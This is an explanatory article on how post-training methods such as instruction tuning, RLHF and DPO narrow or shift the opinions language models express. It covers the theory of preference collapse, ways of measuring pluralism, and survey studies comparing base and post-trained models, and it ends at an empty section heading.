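# How instruction tuning and RLHF change the values a language model expresses and how far they can be steered

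## From base model to assistant, and how expressed values are measured

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what could come next in a text. Developers first pre-train it on a very large body of human writing, which produces a base model that only continues text. Post-training, which covers everything after that, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. It also changes how the model answers questions on which people disagree, such as religion, taxation or duty to one's family. The position a model takes when the prompt specifies no perspective is its default stance. "Values" here means positions that appear in a model's answers. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which adapted opinion polls to language models, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) likewise treat the answers as reflecting the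 people who shaped the model and do not credit the model with opinions of its own.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, the software draws a token from these probabilities, appends it and repeats. Pre-training adjusts the model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the training text.

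This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the training text. Suppose the text includes replies to someone deciding whether to turn down a better job in another city to stay near ageing parents, and 60 percent say "stay" while 40 percent say "go". A model that gives "stay" a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67 on that choice. A model that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.85, because its loss is very high whenever the reply is "go". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason why base models may learn the spread of opinion among the people who wrote the training text. It adds that repeated passes over the same data, or cues in the surrounding text, complicate this explanation.

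Those cues also let one model write in many voices. To continue a speech by Barack Obama well, a network needs some model of Barack Obama, and to continue a forum thread it needs some model of the people arguing in it. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the base model to an author with a large cast of characters. *Out of One, Many* (2022), an early attempt to simulate survey respondents with OpenAI's GPT-3, describes such a model as containing many biases, one for each kind of writer. The voices are not equally likely, though, as *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) points out, and a prompt with little information about the speaker leaves several possible. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares this to a game of 20 questions in which a chatbot answers without choosing an object at the start. Each reply is consistent with the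 earlier ones, and many objects remain possible until late in the game.

A base model can crudely imitate an assistant while still only predicting text. Marks and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant, perhaps after several sample conversations, and let the model write the assistant's next turn.

### Instruction tuning, reward models, RLHF and DPO

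OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant built on GPT-3, uses the standard training recipe in its simplest form. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to supply the human judgments, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

The first stage is instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which contractors write the responses they would like to see. For the question about the job, one of them might write a considerate paragraph that ends by advising the person to stay. Training then raises the probability of that paragraph, token by token, with the same cross-entropy loss as before. Standard practice is to compute the loss only on the assistant's tokens, as *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) notes, so the user's words serve only as context. The training text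 now comes from a small group of screened writers following instructions, rather than from a large number of strangers who disagree. When each prompt has one fixed target response, the loss reaches its minimum only when that response has probability one, as Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*. Ouyang and colleagues trained for 16 passes over roughly 13,000 prompts. The model overfitted after the first pass by the usual measure, but further passes still improved the human ratings.

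Next comes the reward model, a second network that scores responses. For each prompt, labelers ranked between four and nine responses, and each pair in a ranking counts as one comparison. The reward model learns to give every response a single number, r, under an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry model:

P(labeler prefers "stay" to "go") = exp(r_stay) / [exp(r_stay) + exp(r_go)]

The gap between two rewards equals the log odds that a labeler prefers one response to the other. If "stay" wins 60 percent of the comparisons, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The 40 percent who preferred "go" affect the reward model only by making this gap smaller. Disagreement on this scale is common. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time across all types of task.

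Then the reinforcement learning begins, which gives RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) its name. The SFT model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. PPO seeks to maximise

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ SFT model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the SFT model. On the job question the reward gap of 0.41 pulls probability toward "stay", the KL term pulls it back toward the SFT model's mix of answers, and β decides how far it travels (an exact formula gives the result). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model within the range where the reward model is accurate, and that it preserves some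 variety in the answers.

Rafailov and colleagues wanted the same result with less machinery. Their method, DPO, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop, and trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. For a pair in which the labeler preferred "stay", the loss is

−log σ( β log[π(stay)/π_ref(stay)] − β log[π(go)/π_ref(go)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Before training, both ratios equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of "stay" while halving that of "go". The loss falls only to 0.63, so training keeps favouring "stay" over "go". Updates are stronger for pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

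In these two formulas, a larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting model. Dierking and colleagues define β the opposite way, so a larger value lets the model move further from the starting model and means more of what they call post-training pressure. Readers comparing papers need to check which convention each one uses.

Some of this narrowing is deliberate. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a good model should know about a misconception that half the population believes, but should not assert it half the time. The job question has no correct answer, yet the same training shapes how the model responds to it. Ouyang and colleagues say that their model reflects mostly the preferences of their labelers and researchers, and they do not claim that it represents "human values" at large.

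Later training recipes add further stages. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) lists training against a written model specification alongside SFT and RLHF, and describes the combined result as a character, the Assistant. Marks and colleagues build on this idea, hypothesizing that post-training selects and refines one of the personas the model learned in pre-training. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

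### Giving a model a persona

Researchers often want to know whether a model can still answer as someone else. With a base model, they have to write the opening of a document in which that person is already speaking. In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) start with the request "Tell me about yourself", followed by a long first-person life story. In one example, the speaker is in their 60s, grew up poor in the backwoods and sometimes had powdered drink mix and milk for breakfast. The survey question comes next, and the model continues as the person who told the story. With a chat model, researchers usually just tell it to answer as, say, a 60-year-old from a poor rural family.

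Santurkar and colleagues tried three prompt formats. In QA, the prompt contains an earlier multiple-choice question, such as one about party affiliation, with the answer filled in. In BIO, it contains a free-text self-description written as the persona. In PORTRAY, it instructs the model to pretend to be a member of the group.

The prompt format can affect how base and post-trained models compare. Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, gave each kind of model a format that suits it. Base models got an interview in which an earlier turn states the participant's background, and post-trained models got a system instruction, which is text placed ahead of the conversation to set the assistant's behaviour. Any gap between them therefore mixes the effect of training with the effect of the prompt. Using one format for every model keeps the prompt constant, but that format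 may suit one kind of model better. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, used one plain template for base models, then tried each instruction-tuned model on that template and on two chat-style ones and reported its best result. If the instruction-tuned model still does worse, bad formatting is less likely to be the reason.

Base and post-trained models may also differ in kind. Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that a post-trained model given a persona instruction produces the Assistant playing a respondent, while a base model produces the respondent directly. They acknowledge the simpler possibility that post-training just makes outputs less varied.

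### Direction, spread and steerability

"Post-training changed the model's values" can mean several things. The direction of the default may have changed, so that it favors one side more. The spread of answers may have narrowed, so that repeated answers to the same neutral prompt are more alike. Or the model may have lost some in-context steerability, the ability to take up another perspective when the prompt states it or shows examples of it. Dierking and colleagues use the term "default collapse" only when unprompted answers concentrate on one perspective, and they stress that collapse and loss of steerability do not imply each other. They give the example of an assistant that suggests recipes with animal products until it learns that the user is vegan.

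Two invented models make the separation visible. The figures are the share of answers to the job question that say "stay".

| | No perspective stated | Told to put family first | Told to put career first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 97% | 99% | 4% |
| Model B | 55% | 60% | 50% |

Model A has a very narrow default but remains fully steerable. Model B looks balanced but hardly responds to instructions. Changing Model A's default from 97 percent to 3 percent would reverse its direction without changing its spread or steerability. A study that tests only neutral prompts would identify Model A as the problem and miss Model B's resistance to steering.

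Steerability also differs from using examples in a prompt to show a model what task to do, a distinction Sorensen and colleagues draw in *Spectrum Tuning*. A few sample translations bring out a skill the model already has. When the examples are one person's survey answers, they give the model new information that has to override its prior expectations about what people say.

### From answers to numbers

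An opinion distribution is the share of a model's answers that falls on each option, and there are two common ways to obtain it. Santurkar and colleagues calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to its next token. They give the model a survey question with lettered options, record the log probability of each letter as the next token, convert these to ordinary probabilities and rescale them to sum to one. They treat refusal separately. This method takes little compute and needs no sampling, but models tend to favour certain letters or positions whatever the content, so Dierking and colleagues show the options in both orders and average the results. The method also doesn't show what the model would write if it could answer freely.

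The alternative is to let the model answer in its own words many times and have a second model, the judge, sort the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues did this and checked the judge against a human expert. Their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which makes the judge usable but fairly noisy. Dierking and colleagues had a judge place free-text answers on a seven-point scale between two opposed values.

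In both methods, which Grief-Albert and colleagues call emulation, the model answers as a respondent, and the distribution comes from its answers. In estimation, the model instead states directly what share of a population would choose each option.

Comparing a model's distribution of answers with a human one requires a measure of the distance between them. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares the two distributions give to each option. It ignores the order of the options. The 1-Wasserstein distance takes the order into account. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, it is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves.

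| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | None | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | – | – |
| Model P | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Model Q | 10% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Model R | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.50 |

Model P differs from the respondents by 30 percentage points on "a great deal" and 30 on "a fair amount", so its total variation distance is (0.30 + 0.30)/2 = 0.30. Model Q's is also 0.30. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because it also counts how far probability must move to turn the respondents' distribution into the model's. For P, 0.30 of the probability moves one step (0.30 × 1 = 0.30), and for Q, 0.30 moves three steps (0.30 × 3 = 0.90). They divide this distance by its largest possible value, which is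 one less than the number of options, and subtract the result from 1 to get an alignment score of 0.90 for P and 0.70 for Q.

Model R always gives the same answer, but Wasserstein distance still places it closer to the public than Q because that answer lies near the middle. Its average on the 1-to-4 scale is 2.0, exactly the same as the respondents'. A model can therefore have a good average or a modest distance without preserving the public's spread of opinion. As the last row shows, a model with no information about the public can also score respectably by spreading its answers evenly. Grief-Albert and colleagues include such a uniform reference for comparison.

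### Three kinds of pluralism

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues define three standards for answering contested questions well. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out the whole range of reasonable answers, so on the job question it would give the case for staying and the case for going. A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whichever perspective the prompt names. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If 60 percent of that population would say "stay", the model says "stay" in 60 percent of its replies.

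Each of these standards has a drawback. Presenting the range of reasonable answers requires someone to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poorly chosen range creates false balance. Steering a model toward a broadly defined group can produce stereotypes. A model that matches a population's opinions will repeat the harmful ones as often as that population holds them. The standards can also conflict. If a survey finds a 60–40 split, a model that always presents both sides can't reproduce it, because it never gives a one-sided answer. Model A in the table of job answers does well on steerable pluralism and badly on distributional pluralism.

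Distributional pluralism also depends on which population is chosen. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the three categories and adds the separate question of whether the judgments that define success come from a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. Santurkar and colleagues compared their models with US adults overall and with 60 demographic groups. No model could match all the groups perfectly, because they disagree with one another.

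## Why training on preferences concentrates opinion in theory

If 75 percent of annotators prefer "stay" to "go" on the question about the job, a model trained on their judgments under the standard RLHF objective will often say "stay" much closer to 100 percent of the time. It will say "stay" about 75 percent of the time only in a special case. The final rate depends on the model that training started from as well as on the annotators.

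### The optimum of the RLHF objective

For a single prompt x, Dierking and colleagues write the quantity that training maximises as

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where y is a response, r(x, y) is its reward, and π and π_ref are again the model in training and the starting model. The average runs over the responses that π produces. This is the InstructGPT objective with β inverted, so a larger β means a weaker tie to the starting model, and a KL coefficient of 0.1 corresponds to β = 10.

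The best possible π has an exact formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

The distribution π* multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the objective gives −(1/β) × KL(π ‖ π*) plus a term that does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

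For two responses Z(x) cancels, which leaves

π*(stay) / π*(go) = [π_ref(stay) / π_ref(go)] × exp(β × (r_stay − r_go))

With annotators split 75 to 25, a Bradley–Terry reward model learns a gap of ln 3, or about 1.10, and the last factor becomes 3 to the power β. Suppose the starting model gives the two answers equal odds. At β = 1 the optimum favours "stay" by 3 to 1, which reproduces the annotators' 75 percent. At β = 5 it favours "stay" by 243 to 1, or 99.6 percent. Smaller majorities grow in the same way:

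| Annotators who prefer "stay" | "Stay" at β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 | β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 55% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 75% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The top row is the most worrying because chance could easily decide which answer comes out ahead. With 1,000 independent comparisons, the sampling error on a 51 percent majority is about 1.6 percentage points. At β = 100, the model would then give whichever answer came out ahead 98 percent of the time.

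The optimum, which is the same for DPO, depends on β and the reward only through their product, so β values are hard to compare between papers that scale their rewards differently. Below β = 1, the majority shrinks instead of growing, and the 75 percent majority falls to 63 percent at β = 0.5. A unanimous preference implies an infinite reward gap, so the optimum is 100 percent at any β.

If the starting model gave an answer some probability and rewards are finite, no finite β removes that answer completely. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves this and describes it as avoiding mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few possibilities. The guarantee is weak for a minority opinion, since at β = 5 "go" appears in only one reply out of 244.

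### What the formula implies for personas

Now suppose the prompt tells the model to answer as someone who puts career first, and the starting model follows the instruction well, favouring "go" by 50 to 1 (98 percent). The effect of training then depends on whether and how the persona affects the reward.

If the reward does not depend on the persona, "stay" keeps its advantage of ln 3. At β = 1, the odds for "go" fall from 50:1 to about 17:1, and the model still answers in character 94 percent of the time. At β = 5, the reward multiplies the odds for "stay" by 243, and the probability of "go" falls to 17 percent. Above a β of about 3.6, the model gives the majority's answer more often than the persona's.

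If annotators reward answers that follow the persona, the share of "go" need not fall. For example, if they prefer "go" by 75 to 25 on this prompt, the same training makes the model follow the persona even more reliably, while its default on the neutral prompt still narrows to 99.6 percent "stay". RLHF can therefore produce a model that has a very narrow default and is still fully steerable.

The formula gives each prompt x its own optimum, based on that prompt's rewards and starting probabilities, so it doesn't transfer a preference from the neutral prompt to the persona prompt. In practice, a preference can still transfer, because a reward model that has seen few persona prompts may score "stay" highly everywhere after learning to do so from ordinary prompts. The language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that makes "stay" more likely on one prompt can make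 it more likely on others, including prompts that never appeared in training. The theory can't determine how large these effects are, so Dierking and colleagues trained models toward one side of a value and tested them on the other.

### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when RLHF reproduces the split among annotators. They call a model "preference matching" if it gives each response with the probability that the reward model implies, so that a 75–25 split in preferences produces a 75–25 split in answers. Standard RLHF meets this definition when β = 1 and the starting model is uniform over the valid responses, but no real language model is close to uniform.

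If the starting model says "stay" only 20 percent of the time, the annotators' 3-to-1 preference at β = 1 raises that to 43 percent, so the model still gives the majority's answer less than half the time. Better annotation would not help, because the bias persists even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL penalty with another divergence from the same family doesn't remove it either. When the starting model gives one of two answers almost no probability, the trained model almost never gives that answer either, an extreme case that Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse.

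Their proofs assume that the model can represent any distribution over responses, that training finds the global optimum, and that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model or its extension to more than two options. Real training often stops early, which reduces the bias, but Xiao and colleagues point out that the training target remains biased.

They also checked whether real models strongly favor one response before this training begins. For each prompt, they generated two responses and computed how the starting model divided its probability between them. For Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, each response's share was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suggest that length may be responsible, since each extra token multiplies a response's probability by another number below one.

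This is weaker evidence about opinions than about sentences, because a stance's share is the total probability of all its wordings. A particular long paragraph in favour of staying may be a million times less probable than a particular short one in favour of going, yet the model could still favour staying overall because there are many ways to argue for it. At the optimum, a stance's share equals its starting share multiplied by the average of exp(β r) over its wordings, then rescaled so that all the shares sum to one.

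The average can even favor the minority stance. Suppose the model initially gives "stay" and "go" answers equally often, and every "stay" answer has the same reward. Nine in ten "go" answers are weak, and annotators prefer them to "stay" only 25 percent of the time. The other one in ten is well argued, and annotators prefer it 75 percent of the time. Annotators then choose "stay" in 70 percent of comparisons. At β = 5, however, 96 percent of the trained model's answers are "go", and nearly all of those are well argued. Training is therefore guaranteed to concentrate opinion on the majority view only when the wordings of each stance receive similar rewards.

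To remove the bias, Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y|x), which rewards the model for spreading probability across more answers. The optimum is then exactly the distribution that the reward model implies. Applied directly, the method fails on ordinary text because nearly all possible token strings are gibberish and the bonus, unlike the KL penalty, doesn't keep the model near the starting model's fluent text. OPT-1.3B ended with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RLHF (lower values usually mean more natural text). A second version applies the bonus only to responses that are reasonably probable under the starting model.

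That version reduced the mismatch with the reward model's preferences, measured as a KL divergence over pairs of responses, from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. Output entropy, a measure of variety, also fell in both models. The experiments did not test whether matching preferences between pairs of responses would restore a spread of opinions.

### Mode collapse by design

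Training with verifiable rewards does not rely on annotators, who might disagree. In maths, for example, any correct solution earns 1 and any wrong one earns 0. This training can still narrow a model's answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace the narrowing to the same formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They assume that training optimises its objective perfectly and ask whether the resulting model's answers are diverse.

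When two answers start with equal probability, a small difference in reward can make one vastly more likely than the other. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a KL coefficient of 0.001 as common, which means β = 1,000. A reward difference of 0.1 then makes the higher-reward answer more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, the ratio between the answers' probabilities stays the same as in the starting model, whatever the value of β. So if annotators are evenly divided about the job but the starting model favors "stay" by 15 to 1, the ratio is still 15 to 1 after preference training. A strong default can therefore come from pre-training or instruction tuning even when the preference data are neutral.

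When the answer with the higher reward starts out less likely, the KL coefficient β determines which answer the trained model favors. In one simulation, the answer with the higher reward (1.0 against 0.75) began with about one seventh of the other's probability. The formula predicts that it becomes the more likely answer once β falls below 0.132, and in the simulation the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10. The persona example above follows the same rule.

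Researchers disagree about whether the KL penalty in RLHF causes this concentration. The penalty is a "reverse" KL, which averages over the trained model's own outputs. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking because it tolerates missing some peaks in a target distribution. "Forward" KL averages over the target instead and penalises every missed peak. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the concentration to reverse KL and proposes an approximation to forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook intuition applies to models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. They argue that a flexible model can reach the target with either KL, but that the target is itself concentrated. They show that using forward KL as the penalty can also produce concentrated optima.

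*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to maximising average reward, with the KL term only limiting it. This seems the better explanation for a choice between two opinions, since a language model can easily represent any split between "stay" and "go".

Training may also narrow a model's answers further than its optimum requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and gave both answers the same reward. Equal rewards should have preserved the starting ratio of 1s to 2s, but nearly every standard run (all but one) collapsed to a single number, usually the 1 that the starting model already favoured. This is more narrowing than the optimum required, unless the starting ratio was already extreme. One plausible reason is that the model learns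 only from answers it samples, so an answer that becomes rare by chance has fewer opportunities to recover.

A more open-ended test, by contrast, showed no clear loss of diversity. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts with a reward model, then counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative questions. The starting model averaged 4.01, and the models trained with two standard reinforcement learning methods averaged 3.96 and 3.88, with standard errors of about 0.25. An objective with a narrow optimum therefore does not always narrow the model within a realistic amount of training.

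Their remedy raises the reward of good but improbable answers so that, at the optimum, all answers above a chosen quality threshold are equally likely. In the test with integers, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On contested questions, giving views equal shares would be a different goal from matching a population, because a view held by 5 percent would appear as often as one held by 95 percent. Dierking and colleagues instead propose stance-distribution matching, which lets the developer set the shares.

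### Annotators' preference for typical text

In both of these accounts, concentration would occur even if annotators judged every response perfectly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add a cause in the judgments themselves. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may prefer the more conventional of two equally good responses. The paper models this as

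r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. The second term is larger for responses that the starting model already finds probable. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β r_true(x, y))

If α is positive, the exponent is above one and sharpens the starting model's preferences, even between equally good answers. For example, if the starting model answers "stay" 70 percent of the time and both answers are equally good, the optimum at α = 0.57 is to answer "stay" 79 percent of the time for β = 1 and 96 percent for β = 5.

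The value 0.57 comes from a test on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings. The response with the higher probability per token under a base model tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5.

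These estimates establish a correlation, but they are weaker evidence of bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear prose may be both more predictable and more helpful. If so, part of α measures real quality. The test also used probability per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so the percentages above illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how any particular model will behave. In addition, HelpSteer is not a dataset of political or moral disagreements. A preference for familiar wording would favour one opinion over another only to the extent that one is easier to put in familiar words.

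The paper's remedy is to change the prompt without retraining the model. A model gives more varied answers when asked for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities than when asked for one joke. Across the creative writing tasks, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. The result fits the point that each prompt has its own optimum, so a model can be very narrow on one prompt and keep much of its variety on another.

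### Instruction tuning on one answer per prompt

Instruction tuning has no reward to amplify, so it concentrates opinion differently. When each prompt has one target response, that response contains no information about what other people would have written. The cross-entropy loss keeps pushing the response's probability toward 100 percent, and raising it from 90 to 99 percent still cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010. At 100 percent, the model gives no probability to any other response, including those that the contractor who wrote the target would have found equally acceptable.

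If 75 of 100 contractors write "stay" and 25 write "go" for the same prompt, the instruction-tuning loss is lowest when the model gives those answers 75 and 25 percent of the time, just as in pre-training. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to instruction tuning minimising the forward KL to its target distribution, which penalises a model for missing any part of that distribution. With the same split, preference training at β = 5 would make the model answer "stay" 99.6 percent of the time.

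Instruction datasets may contain many similar questions answered by different people, though most do not contain 100 answers to one question. A model that generalises across the similar questions could learn the 75–25 split. A model trained for many passes over the data can instead memorise the answer to each question, and its behaviour on new questions then depends on which features of the old ones it associated with each answer. If all the contractors follow the same guidelines, their answers agree, and even a model that generalises perfectly will give a narrow range of answers by default.

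*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports this dependence on the data. In its experiments, supervised fine-tuning showed no inherent bias toward collapse. It could move models toward the target whether their outputs began less varied or more varied than the target.

When the instruction-tuning targets are narrow, preference training starts from an already narrow model. In the table above, training on a 55–45 split among annotators moved an evenly divided model to 73 percent "stay" at β = 5. If instruction tuning has first moved the model to 90 percent, the same preference training moves it to 96 percent.

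## Surveys of default opinions before and after post-training

The theory predicts that preference training will amplify whichever view the reward favours, but not which view that will be. To find out, researchers give base and post-trained models the same opinion survey with no political persona in the prompt. On political questions, most comparisons find post-trained models to the left of base models. The size of the shift varies between model families and question formats, and part of the shift may come from base models whose answers hardly depend on what the question is about.

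### OpinionQA

In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues built the OpinionQA dataset from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. It contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, race, privacy and family life, and the answers thousands of Americans gave to each poll. The researchers put the questions to nine language models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs without naming a demographic group in the prompt. They defined a model's representativeness as how closely its distribution of answers matches that of the US public, or of one of 60 demographic groups, using a score based on Wasserstein distance and averaged over all questions.

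Each of the 60 groups matched the public as a whole better than any model did. Most models agreed with the public about as closely as Democrats and Republicans agree with each other on climate change. In a policy brief on the same work, Santurkar and colleagues report that models fine-tuned with human feedback represented the public less well than models without that training.

The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. The opinions of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberals and of people with high incomes and more education. AI21's one feedback-trained model still resembled the base models.

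*PersonalLLM* (2024), a later paper on adapting chatbots to individual users, gives the group scores for four of the models. The table compares ada, a small base model, with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.662 | −0.149 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.684 | −0.126 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.706 | −0.116 |
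| Liberal | 0.799 | 0.721 | −0.078 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.712 | −0.079 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.693 | −0.140 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 | −0.099 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.685 | −0.150 |
| Postgraduate | 0.800 | 0.717 | −0.083 |

Text-davinci-003 scored lower than ada for every group, including liberals. It counts as closer to liberals only because its score dropped less for them than for conservatives. Much of the general drop probably occurred because the model typically gave more than 99 percent of its probability to a single option, while the members of any group disagree among themselves. Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's answers until nearly all the weight lay on the most common one, to see whose typical answer the model gave. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to the sharpened views of liberals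 and moderates. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99 percent. On religion, however, it aligned with conservatives.

These figures can't isolate the effect of post-training. Text-davinci-003 is 500 times larger than ada. Davinci is a base model of the same size as text-davinci-003, but OpenAI built text-davinci-002 and 003 on a different model. Ada may also have scored high partly because its answers were spread evenly across the options. When the prompt named a group, most models moved somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but ada did not.

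Later studies reused the method on other models. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) calculated representativeness for nine models on a subset of the questions, and Llama 2 70B, a base model, scored highest. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) tested GPT-4.1, a much newer OpenAI model, on a nearly identical set of questions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, close to text-davinci-003's 0.719 and 0.680. OpenAI's default therefore kept roughly the same lean across several generations of models, but without GPT-4.1's base model there is no way to tell how much of that lean came from post-training.

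Santurkar and colleagues note that studies before OpinionQA had found left-leaning, pro-environmental stances in feedback-trained models. Perez and colleagues (2022) used statements generated by language models, and Hartmann and colleagues (2023) used political tests.

### Matched base and post-trained models

A cleaner comparison is between a base model and the post-trained model that the same developer made from it. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, made this comparison for three model families, using policy questions from the 2022 and 2024 editions of the Cooperative Election Study, a large US voter survey. They asked each model every question five times in each of two answer orders and kept its most common answer. They then used principal component analysis to place the models on the same left–right scale as the human respondents.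 On the 2022 scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.

| Family | Shift to the left, 2022 survey | Shift to the left, 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

All three post-trained models ended up near the average strong Democrat, but their base models differed more. On the 2022 survey, the Llama base model already stood at −1.73, between weak and strong Democrats, while the other two were within about a point of voters who identify with neither party. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly amplifies the lean, and that pre-training data is not its main source. Llama's post-training is better described as amplifying the lean, since the base model already had it.

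They also surveyed a wider set of 43 models and found that the lean varied by issue. Across all pairs of model and issue, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3 percent were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Most models were to the left of strong Democrats on healthcare, government spending, climate and welfare. On gun control, immigration and taxes, most fell between strong Democrats and strong Republicans. The results also depended on how positions were measured. When the prompt asked the models to vote on real bills as members of Congress, their positions spread across most of the gap between the two parties.

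Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, found the same leftward shift in older models from the Falcon, Llama and Mistral families. They used 89 statements from an academic survey, the joint questionnaire of the European Values Study and World Values Survey, and a popular online quiz, the Political Compass Test, so the result doesn't depend on questions about US legislation. In all three families, the base models scored around zero and the post-trained models scored to the left. The most left-leaning model was only about halfway to the extreme, and GPT-4 was fairly close to the centre despite its post-training.

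Post-training can also make a model less willing to take a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested models on social media posts by politicians and compared the base and instruction-tuned versions in three families. Neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. A survey that offers only "support" and "oppose" cannot record this change, so a model could move left on Aldahoul and colleagues' scale and still become more neutral when it is allowed to decline to take a side.

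### Forced choices and free text

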